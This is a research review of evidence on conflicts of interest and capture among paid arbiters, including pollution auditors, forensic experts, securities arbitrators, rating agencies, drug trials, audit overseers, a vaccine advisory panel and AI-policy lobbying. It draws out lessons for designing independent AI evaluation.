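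Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Because this compares each firm with itself, the difference cannot be explained by better firms having joined the new system.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41, and it falls to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues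 attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants just above it, so accurate reports gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to cut pollution.

### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four parts contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. If a central fund paid the fee but auditors were not randomly assigned, a plant could still choose a lenient one. An auditor paid a higher fee could keep inventing numbers if nobody re-checked the work.

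When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction, so some other change at the start of that year could be responsible. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks had an effect, because firms began reporting more accurately at plants under the old rules right after a surprise re-check at one of them.

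This uncertainty matters for proposals to reform AI testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Like the Gujarat system, this would take both the choice and the payment of evaluators away from the company. But a committee, not a lottery, would assign evaluators, matching them to the work. Retesting would follow documented signs of risk, and the fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to expect such a fund to do better than company-chosen evaluators, but it doesn't show whether the fund would do as well as the Gujarat system without random re-checks and accuracy pay.

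The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors, in which case someone would have had to check the colleges too. They say their estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 rests on strong assumptions.

### Experts who scored the same offenders

The Gujarat auditors had a financial reason to please their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) looked for bias in experts who earned the same fee whatever they concluded.

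Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing offenders if they agreed to score files later for $100 each. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 returned about three weeks later to score what they believed were live cases. A lawyer met them for 15 minutes and told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Every expert then scored the same real case files, with identifying details removed. Only four guessed the deception, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

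On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which requires the expert to judge an offender's personality, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an expert for the prosecution would outscore one for the defence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement between scorers should produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. Courts usually treat a score of 30 as the threshold for danger, so six points can matter a great deal.

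The two sides differed less on the second tool, the Static-99, which is more standardised. This suggests that any arbiter could reduce the bias, though not remove it, by replacing general impressions with fixed scoring rules where possible.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert leaned towards the side that hired them. But few seem to have suspected themselves. When Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores, those in public service thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, and older experts thought younger ones were.

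Both groups earned the same fee, so a larger payment cannot explain the gap, although some experts may have hoped for more work. A brief meeting and a sense of being on a team were apparently enough to produce it. The effect is not limited to industry, since the prosecution is part of the state.

### Replications and failures to replicate

Later experiments have produced mixed results. *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions* (Sauerland and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with 143, 139 and 123 students. The students received a file on alleged child abuse and a letter from either the defence or the prosecution. In all three experiments, their assessments leaned towards the side that had appointed them. Telling them to weigh the arguments for and against did not remove the bias, nor did giving them three alternative scenarios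 to consider.

Arbiyah and colleagues then ran a similar experiment online with 205 law and criminology students in Belgium and the Netherlands (*The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*, 2023). They found no allegiance bias. They suggest several reasons: almost half of those who started dropped out, the students may not have paid attention to the letter, and judges lead the inquiry in both countries' legal systems, so an expert may feel less attached to a side.

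The most recent test, Otzipka and Volbert's *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), used 159 people who knew how psychologists assess the credibility of testimony. Some worked for the defence, some for the alleged victim's lawyer and some for the court. Average credibility ratings differed in the expected direction between the two opposing sides, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The groups did differ in which evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1 to +1, the defence's experts scored 0.19 lower than those of the alleged victim's lawyer, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Half of the participants had to compare rival hypotheses in a grid, a method that intelligence analysts use, but this made no significant difference to either measure.

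Allegiance bias is therefore real in some settings, but one cannot assume that it affects every paid expert equally. Murrie and colleagues used practising professionals who believed the work was genuine, which makes their result more relevant to AI evaluators than an online exercise with students, but they have only one such sample. Otzipka and Volbert note earlier work in which allegiance bias appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous, as much of the evidence on AI risk is.

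These designs also share a flaw. The participants heard from a lawyer or read a letter that stressed one side's points, so even someone with no loyalty to the employer could have reached a slanted conclusion. To isolate the employer's effect, researchers would have to give every group the same balanced briefing and change only the name of the client.

### Judgements that people believe

An expert who gives a slanted opinion may be lying or may sincerely believe it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, examined this by comparing the public statements and private judgements of people affiliated with an interested party. The private judgements were also biased, even when people had clear incentives to be objective, and were consistent with the public statements. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

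This supports the theory of moral seduction in Moore, Tetlock and colleagues' *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The theory is hard to reconcile with the economic models of capture, in which the arbiter knows the truth and decides whether to hide it.

The Gujarat auditors look much more like the people in those models. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows it is false, and one with a reason to be accurate knows to take the sample. Experts scoring psychopathy may not know what to change even if they want to be accurate. Penalties and pay tied to accuracy therefore seem better suited to measurements than to judgements. For judgements, the safeguards have to act earlier, by controlling who selects the expert and, where possible,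 hiding who the client is. An evaluator testing a model will usually know who built it, but a scientist reviewing a written safety case need not know whether the developer, a regulator or a campaign group commissioned the review.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed experimentally that disclosure can backfire for two reasons. People discount advice less than they should, even when they know the adviser has a conflict. Advisers may also exaggerate more after disclosing, because they expect their advice to be discounted and because they feel that a fair warning has given them moral licence. The same researchers examined the advisers' two motives separately in *When Sunlight Fails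 to Disinfect* (2011).

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave readers worse informed, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator who thinks its model deserves a risk score of 50. Without disclosure, the evaluator reports 40, and slightly suspicious readers settle on 42. With disclosure, the evaluator reports 30, and readers correct by 7 points and settle on 37. Disclosure helps only if it increases the readers' correction by more than it increases the evaluator's understatement. Here the correction grows by 5 points and the understatement by 10.

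Other experiments have found that disclosure works. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that some researchers think feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm in real life. Cain and Banker are sceptical, and argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their objection is fair where bias is sincere, although Cain helped to make the original case against disclosure and is hardly neutral.

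Reputation and competition might also keep advisers honest. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports an experiment in which advisers with reputations to protect told clients about the value of jars of coins, and had a reason to make a particular jar seem valuable. Disclosing this conflict of interest could still make matters worse, but disclosure might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In the credit-rating model, by contrast, competition helps issuers shop for flattering ratings. The difference is that the clients choosing advisers in the experiment wanted to know what the jars were worth, whereas a company choosing a rating agency wants a high rating. Competition between AI evaluators is therefore more likely to help if the buyer is an insurer or a government department than if it is the developer.

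These experiments don't justify keeping interests secret. They study people who are warned about an adviser's conflict of interest and can only decide how much to trust the advice. A committee that appoints evaluators can use the same information to reject a conflicted candidate, so no one has to judge how much to discount that person's advice.

### Pollution readings and AI risk findings

Other people could check the readings of Gujarat's auditors. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could sample the same chimney with the same method a few days later.

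Some findings about AI come close to this. If an evaluator reports that a particular version of a model answered 70 of 100 dangerous chemistry questions correctly, a second team with the same access can ask the questions again. Random re-testing would catch invented results and might catch selective ones, but it would check only the score. Whether a score of 70 means that the model would help a novice make a weapon is a judgement, and repeating the test can't check it. That judgement is more like a psychopathy score, or an opinion on the abuse case that Otzipka and Volbert wrote to have no correct answer.

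Paying evaluators for accuracy becomes difficult here. A fund could reward an evaluator for agreeing with a second one, but the evaluator would then have a reason to predict the other's opinion instead of forming their own. Two evaluators from the same company or movement would agree easily and could both be wrong.

Researchers can nevertheless detect bias without knowing the correct answer by comparing groups, as Murrie and colleagues did. An experiment on AI could give evaluators the same safety case and randomly tell each one that the client was a developer, a safety campaign, a government or a neutral court. Differences between the groups' average risk ratings would reveal industry, state and ideological influence. The neutral group would provide a baseline. Murrie and colleagues had only two opposing groups, so they could not tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the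 defence's too low, or both.

Kalkar and colleagues call for future research of this sort on how conflicts of interest, cognitive biases and organisational conditions affect AI evaluators' judgements. They think political and ideological conflicts will be harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, the size Arbiyah and colleagues take from Sauerland's experiments, such a study would need about 70 evaluators in each group, or 280 for four groups. Detecting an effect of 0.85 would take only about 22 in each. Deception would be harder in a small profession whose members talk to one another, and it may work only once. Boccaccini said of the forensic experts he and Murrie had fooled, "We're pretty sure they'll never believe us again."

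## Measured outcomes for arbitrators, rating agencies, auditors and expert panels

Several older fields have records of thousands of findings by evaluators whom clients usually chose themselves. Because nobody assigned the payers at random, researchers look for some feature of the rules that can stand in for an experiment, such as a list of names drawn by lottery, a date on which the payer changed, or two agencies judging the same bond.

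### Arbitrators whom either side can strike

Nearly every American brokerage contract bars the customer from suing and sends disputes to private arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, administers the arbitration rules and keeps a roster of more than 7,000 arbitrators. Under the rules in force from 2007 to 2017, a computer drew ten names at random for each seat on a case. Each side could strike up to four and had to rank the others, and the seat went to the person with the best combined ranking.

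*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studies 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. It estimates each arbitrator's leaning by comparing awards in the same place and period, controlling for the allegations, the products involved, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

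Knowing who the arbitrator was raised the share of the variation in awards that the researchers could explain from 19% to 55%. About half of that rise is a statistical artefact, since the share still reached 37% when they shuffled the arbitrators among the cases at random. The remaining 18 points are a fairer measure of how much the choice of arbitrator matters, and that is still a large effect.

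If both sides knew the arbitrators' records, each would strike the people who favoured the other, and an arbitrator's leaning would not affect the chance of being chosen. The researchers could see the computer-drawn lists for 536 cases. On those lists, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were roughly 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. Differences between cases cannot explain this, because it compares people on the same list.

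The likely reason is that firms know the arbitrators better. In an earlier summary of the work, Egan and colleagues wrote that the average firm had been through about 100 arbitrations, while most customers go through one at most. Customers who hired a lawyer specialising in these cases ended up with arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators unrepresented customers got. Before 2007, each side could strike as many arbitrators' names as it liked. After FINRA set the limit at four, the firms' advantage fell by more than half, which is further evidence for this explanation.

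Striking also changes how arbitrators behave, because they earn about $300 a hearing and nothing for being on the roster. Egan and colleagues built a model in which each arbitrator has a private view of the fair award and weighs their dislike of departing from it against the chance of earning the fee. Firms strike the four most generous people on the list, so every arbitrator wants to be slightly less generous than the others, and the whole pool moves towards the industry. If arbitrators cared only about money, all of them would end up as favourable to firms as possible. The researchers used the rise in awards after 2007 to estimate how much arbitrators care about fairness. They infer that an arbitrator would cut an award by one percentage point of the claim for an extra $100 of income.

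In the calibrated model, the average award would rise from 53% to 61% of the claim if neither side had any say in selection. On the average claim of about $750,000, that eight-point difference is $60,000. About 4.5 points come from firms striking arbitrators more skillfully than customers do, and 3.5 come from the whole pool drifting in firms' favor. A customer with an excellent lawyer can avoid the loss from striking but not the loss from the drift.

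The direction of this bias is better established than its size. The $60,000 is a model estimate, and large claims pull it upwards. Eight percentage points of the median claim would be only $19,200. The earlier version, which used about 9,000 disputes, estimated the gain at $40,000. The model also defines "fair" as what arbitrators privately think is fair. Roughly 40% of them have worked in the securities industry, so the benchmark may itself favour firms.

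Egan and colleagues also estimated the effects of reforms that FINRA had considered. Doubling the fee would lower the average award by 6 points, because arbitrators would try harder to please whoever selects them. In Gujarat, a higher audit fee accompanied better reporting, but the plants there could no longer choose their auditors. Raising the number of strikes from four to six would also lower customers' awards by about 6 points, while lengthening the list from ten names to fifteen would raise them by 3.7. Most of these results depend on customers knowing less than firms. If both were equally informed, the median award would match the median arbitrator's view of what is fair, and strikes would work as intended.

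This could affect AI evaluation. Suppose a state agency and a developer must choose among three evaluators, one lenient, one moderate and one strict. Each side may veto one, and a coin toss decides if two remain. If both sides know the evaluators' records, the moderate one always gets the work. If only the developer knows the records and the agency vetoes at random, the strict one never gets the work and the lenient one gets it half the time. Equal vetoes therefore help only if an agency new to the field can see every evaluator's past findings.

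### Bond ratings when the payer changed

Investors used to pay for bond ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P to rate the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to test how ratings depend on who pays for them.

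While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. When S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from generous ratings.

This is strong evidence that the change of payer caused the change in ratings. Each bond has its own benchmark, so a recession or a new banking rule that affected both agencies would not create a gap between them. A general revision of S&P's methods should have raised all its ratings, and that did not happen. The design has two limits. It covers a single switch by one agency, and it cannot show which agency was right before 1974. Subscribers may complain more about a bond that defaults than about a good bond they missed, so an agency paid by subscribers might rate too harshly.

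The rating-shopping model addresses a different problem, which is that issuers can take their business to another agency. Kalkar and colleagues blame this for the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities before 2008. Jiang and colleagues' result suggests that who pays affects ratings even when two agencies rate the same bond and investors can compare the ratings.

This method suits AI testing because it needs very few arbiters. If a government pays one evaluator and the developer pays another to test the same version of a model, the gap between their findings is some evidence of how payment affects judgment, even if no other evaluators exist. A single gap could reflect a difference in skill, but that explanation is much less plausible if the gap closes when the payer changes.

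### Drug and device trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on paid research. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

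The reviewers found little sign of the obvious explanation, sloppy or dishonest work, in the usual checks on trial quality. Sponsored trials did better than others on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who receives which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored trials matched their results less often than the conclusions of independent studies did.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard quality checks cannot account for the industry bias. Those checks mostly don't cover the remaining ways a sponsor can bias results. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival or a poor dose of a strong one, measure the outcome most likely to improve, leave disappointing trials unpublished, or write up a modest result as a success.

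Part of the gap may come from how companies choose which products to test, rather than from bias. A company that abandons weak drugs early will run more successful trials than a university that tests whatever seems interesting. The review compares existing studies, so it cannot fully separate this kind of selection from bias. Selection is a weaker explanation when sponsored and independent trials test the same drug for the same condition.

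For an AI evaluator, the equivalent danger is an honest and careful test of the wrong thing. A developer could ask for a test of whether its model answers dangerous questions in English when the real weakness is in other languages. Random re-testing of the kind used in Gujarat would confirm the score without revealing that weakness. Safeguards have to cover who chooses the question and whether the result is published regardless of what it shows. American drug regulation separates payment from control. Since 1992, as Kalkar and colleagues note, companies have paid fees for the review of their trials, but the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the product is safe. The companies still design and run the trials, so the arrangement protects the agency's judgement more than the evidence it reviews.

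### Officials with an eye on the next job

A company can also influence an arbiter by later hiring its staff. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, many of whom leave to work for the law firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

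That result alone could mean that firms hire examiners who already favor their kind of application. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that an examiner might have joined but did not. Much of the leniency extended to these firms too, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents drew fewer citations, a common measure of a patent's value. Patent offices suit this kind of study because each examiner decides many applications from many firms, so researchers can compare how an examiner treats a future employer with how the same examiner treats other firms.

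The prospect of a job can also make officials stricter. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, across 284 civil cases over accounting misstatements. They tested whether lawyers who hope for private jobs go easy on the other side to win its favour or fight hard to show their skill. The results mostly supported the second, with signs of the first among lawyers based in Washington.

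These findings are compatible. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants a lawyer whom the SEC respects, and a record of easy settlements makes a lawyer less attractive to the firm. A patent examiner who rejects a firm's applications shows little that the firm values. The effect seems to depend on whether the future employer is hiring for skill or goodwill, and on whether outsiders can see an official's good work.

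In AI testing, a developer's safety team may well want to hire the person who found a flaw that everyone else missed, which gives testers a career incentive to be rigorous. Publishing evaluators' findings under their names would strengthen that incentive. But much of the work is confidential, so a tester can please one possible employer by softening a paragraph in an unpublished report that other employers won't see. A long ban on moving to industry would remove the career incentives for both rigor and leniency, but would probably deter some of a government institute's best applicants. A shorter ban on joining a company whose model the tester has recently judged would do less harm to recruitment.

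### The audit overseer

Companies in the United States choose and pay their own financial auditors. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress kept that arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors' work. Compulsory fees on listed companies and broker-dealers fund the Board, and a company that refuses to pay faces legal action.

Kalkar and colleagues model their pooled fund on the Board. However, the Board's fees pay only for the overseer, and auditors still depend on their clients. The Board's record is therefore evidence about inspecting auditors paid by their clients, but it does not show how auditors would behave if a fund chose and paid them.

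Inspections seem to improve audits. Some foreign governments refused to let American inspectors examine local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared those auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began, so inspection is the most likely cause. However, governments that refused access may differ in other ways, and a warning is only a rough sign of a good audit, since an auditor who fears inspectors may warn too often.

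The Board's own staff proved open to capture. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Others at the Board later passed on more lists, and prosecutors said one of these employees was hoping for a job at KPMG. KPMG partners used the lists to review and improve the paperwork of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges. Compulsory fees had kept the industry from cutting off the Board's budget, but they didn't stop its staff from wanting jobs at the firms they inspected. Choosing inspections at the last moment, like the unannounced visits in Gujarat, would have made the leaked lists far less useful.

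The fees do not protect the Board from the government either. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the SEC dismiss them only for good cause. The SEC removed the chair in 2021, after a Democratic administration took office. Another chair resigned at the SEC's request in 2025, after a Republican administration took office. That year, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board and moved its work into the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate. The Board was still operating as an independent nonprofit under the SEC when Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

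### Few auditors and few clients

Of these fields, auditing has the market structure closest to that of AI testing. Four firms audit most large American companies, which limits the penalties a regulator can threaten. Barring KPMG would have left its clients with three large firms to choose from, some of which could not have audited them because they were already selling them other services. A government with three or four competent AI evaluators would face the same difficulty, and the evaluators would know that it did.

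The pressure to favor clients is stronger when an evaluator has few of them. A FINRA arbitrator who offends one brokerage loses perhaps $1,200 for a typical case and can earn it back on another. An AI evaluator with four possible clients may lose a quarter of its market by offending one. Kalkar and colleagues describe independent AI evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a small group of companies. The arbitration model would predict that evaluators in this position drift strongly toward developers, even if no developer complained about a finding.

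Small numbers also limit what researchers can measure. Egan and colleagues needed thousands of cases to separate an arbitrator's leaning from the merits of the claims, and even then shuffled data produced an impressive-looking result. A field with five evaluators and a few dozen reports could not support that analysis. Researchers could still compare two findings on the same model, or one evaluator's work before and after the payer changes. Both comparisons require a record of every commissioned evaluation, including those a developer stopped or kept private.

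Two existing arrangements do not need a large market. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and has one committee to oversee its research and another to review it. Kalkar and colleagues recommend drawing on both arrangements but give no measured outcomes for either.

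### Capture by appointment

The arbiters discussed so far were open to pressure from paying clients or future employers. Arbiters can also face pressure from the officials who appoint them. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts, has recommended vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. By law, health insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient.

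On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. Kennedy, a long-time critic of vaccines, said they had acted "as a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to BioSpace's *Postponed ACIP Meeting Rescheduled for Mid-March*. The first replacements followed two days later. The new panel then voted three times to change existing advice:

- In June 2025, it voted that makers of flu vaccines should stop using thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
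- In September, it moved Covid vaccines from routine use to a decision between doctor and patient.
- In December, it voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, to individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

The government sometimes changed vaccine recommendations without consulting the panel. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

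Medical groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued, and the federal judge found that they were likely to win (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). American law requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their members' viewpoints and in the functions they perform. Judge Murphy wrote that, even on the most generous reading, only six of the 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines, and two of those six had been appointed so recently that the court assumed they were qualified. Choosing members had normally taken about two years, with an open call for candidates and a review of their conflicts of interest, but this time it had taken a few months at most. The order of 16 March 2026 suspended the appointments, the January schedule and all the new panel's votes (Georgetown University Center for Children and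 Families, 2026, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*).

Murphy did not decide whether the panel had been captured. The plaintiffs had also argued that Kennedy exerted undue influence over the new members, but the panel's lack of balance was enough for the ruling without settling that question. The court also did not rule that the votes were medically wrong. Because the case involves a single panel replaced once, researchers have no comparison group, and it cannot provide evidence as clear as the bond study's.

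The case nevertheless fits the definition of capture better than most. Kennedy, the interested party, acted openly, and within months the findings changed towards views he already held. Because he is a minister, this would be state capture. It also has an ideological side, since Newsday reports that activists in the "medical freedom" movement welcomed the dismissals. The best argument against the label is that an elected government may change policy. But the government changed the committee's members while its charter, in a version that Kennedy had signed, still called for experts in vaccines. According to the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026), the CDC renewed the charter with new wording in April 2026, which is closer to an open political choice.

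Kennedy accused the old panel of being captured by industry. Its votes in favour of vaccines do not prove this, since an honest panel would also recommend a vaccine that works.

The law on balanced membership worked, but slowly. Nine months passed between the dismissals and the order, and the new panel's advice had been in force for much of that time. A separate rule requiring agencies to write down how they will balance each committee was removed from the federal regulations in December 2025. The dismissed experts did not return, so suspending their successors left the panel unable to work. In its request for a faster appeal, the government complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*).

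The government appealed only the block on 13 appointees and let the rest of the order stand. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief judge of the appeals court said it was hard to know what harm the block was meant to address, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. In late October, Georgetown Law's case tracker, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, listed no decision. The committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since March. The administration said the committee lacked the quorum needed to issue recommendations on flu shots.

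## Studies of lobbying and campaign money in AI policy

AI policy is too new to have produced thousands of comparable decisions, as securities arbitration and bond rating have. Researchers have instead studied influence over it through the views of insiders, press coverage, and the comments that agencies publish. Journalists have added campaign filings, which give more exact sums. Most of this evidence concerns pressure on the legislators and agencies that write an arbiter's mandate and set its budget. That pressure may not change what the arbiter finds.

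### What insiders reported

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most at the time.

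Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss and on what terms, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, academic capture in 10, and information management, which is mostly withholding facts about models, in nine. Only four experts thought that donations and gifts were already important. A fifth correctly predicted that they would become so.

Agenda-setting is the form of industry influence most relevant to bodies that judge AI risk claims. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics, although it covers very little of the harm. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics. An evaluator that measures only what developers suggest also lets them set the agenda, even if its measurements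 are accurate.

The former staffer also explained why academic capture is hard to detect. A company can fund researchers who already agree with it, which skews the published literature in its favor even though every researcher is sincere and none has changed their mind.

These are perceptions, and the method shaped them. Experts who are given a list of mechanisms will probably recognise more of them than they would have named unprompted, and "agenda-setting" is broad enough to cover any argument that catches on. The sample was not random. Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence, so their results cannot show whether companies have more or less sway than the safety movement. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research organisation that has taken large grants from the safety movement's main funder. That doesn't discredit the interviews, but it is as relevant to readers as a company's grant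 would be.

### A count of news reports

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which companies might capture regulation, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hype and "playing victim". Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they saw, with a final count of 249 instances.

Of the 100 articles, 25 were stories that researchers had shared in a private forum because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods, which covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. (The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as coverage of those events.) Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles, and revolving-door appointments appeared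 in 24% and 5%, respectively. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many articles came from each source, and the Reuters set is the better guide.

Even there, 64 of the 75 articles contained at least one mechanism, but the list of mechanisms is broad. It includes media campaigns, lobbying (defined as communication intended to influence decisions), and governments repeating industry's arguments while playing down others. An article about a company telling a minister that a rule would cost too much would count, whether or not the company was right or the minister listened. Most of the 249 are attempts at influence or ordinary politics, whereas capture requires that somebody caused a shift in policy.

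Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but a count like theirs cannot establish that. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

The count of 249 is also unreliable. Before comparing notes, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. This is a recognised method, but a different pair of readers using the same list could easily have reached a very different count.

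Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common group of mechanisms was evasion of existing law on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. A company that can ignore a rule has less need to capture the people who write it. A grantmaker Wei interviewed had similarly said that technology companies broke rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening.

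News reports may also miss quiet influence. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the New York Times in which 67% of the people quoted on AI represented technology companies and 6% represented civil society. The newspaper called the company representatives experts and the civil society representatives sceptics, which is relevant to how a person comes to be treated as a neutral authority. Birhane's laboratory receives money from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and a programme of the Omidyar Group, and none of the 27 mechanisms the study lists involves pressure from foundations or campaigners.

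### What commenters cite

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 public comments for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, from 40 AI-related dockets (files for proposed rules and requests for information) at ten American federal agencies. They discarded comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited, and checked the method against documents they had labelled by hand.

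At equal length, business comments cited fewer sources than comments from any other group except private individuals. Government bodies, universities, civil-society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Wagner's account of information capture suggests that companies win by overwhelming agencies with technical material, which would lead us to expect business comments full of evidence.

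Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. Their evidence weakens the simplest version of the theory, but less than it first appears to. Wagner's complaint was about volume, which a comparison at equal length leaves out. The researchers also excluded reports and other material appended to the comments, which is where a flood of technical documents would be. A developer's real advantage is its unpublished data, which it can describe or keep quiet about without citing anything.

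Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses leave it to their associations to make arguments backed by sources. Two of Wei's interviewees said that large companies have the most control over what associations say, so industry's arguments as a whole may be better sourced than they appear from the figures for businesses alone.

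Commenters often cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil-society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. If repeated self-citation can mislead an agency, the risk comes from a few active organisations across all four groups.

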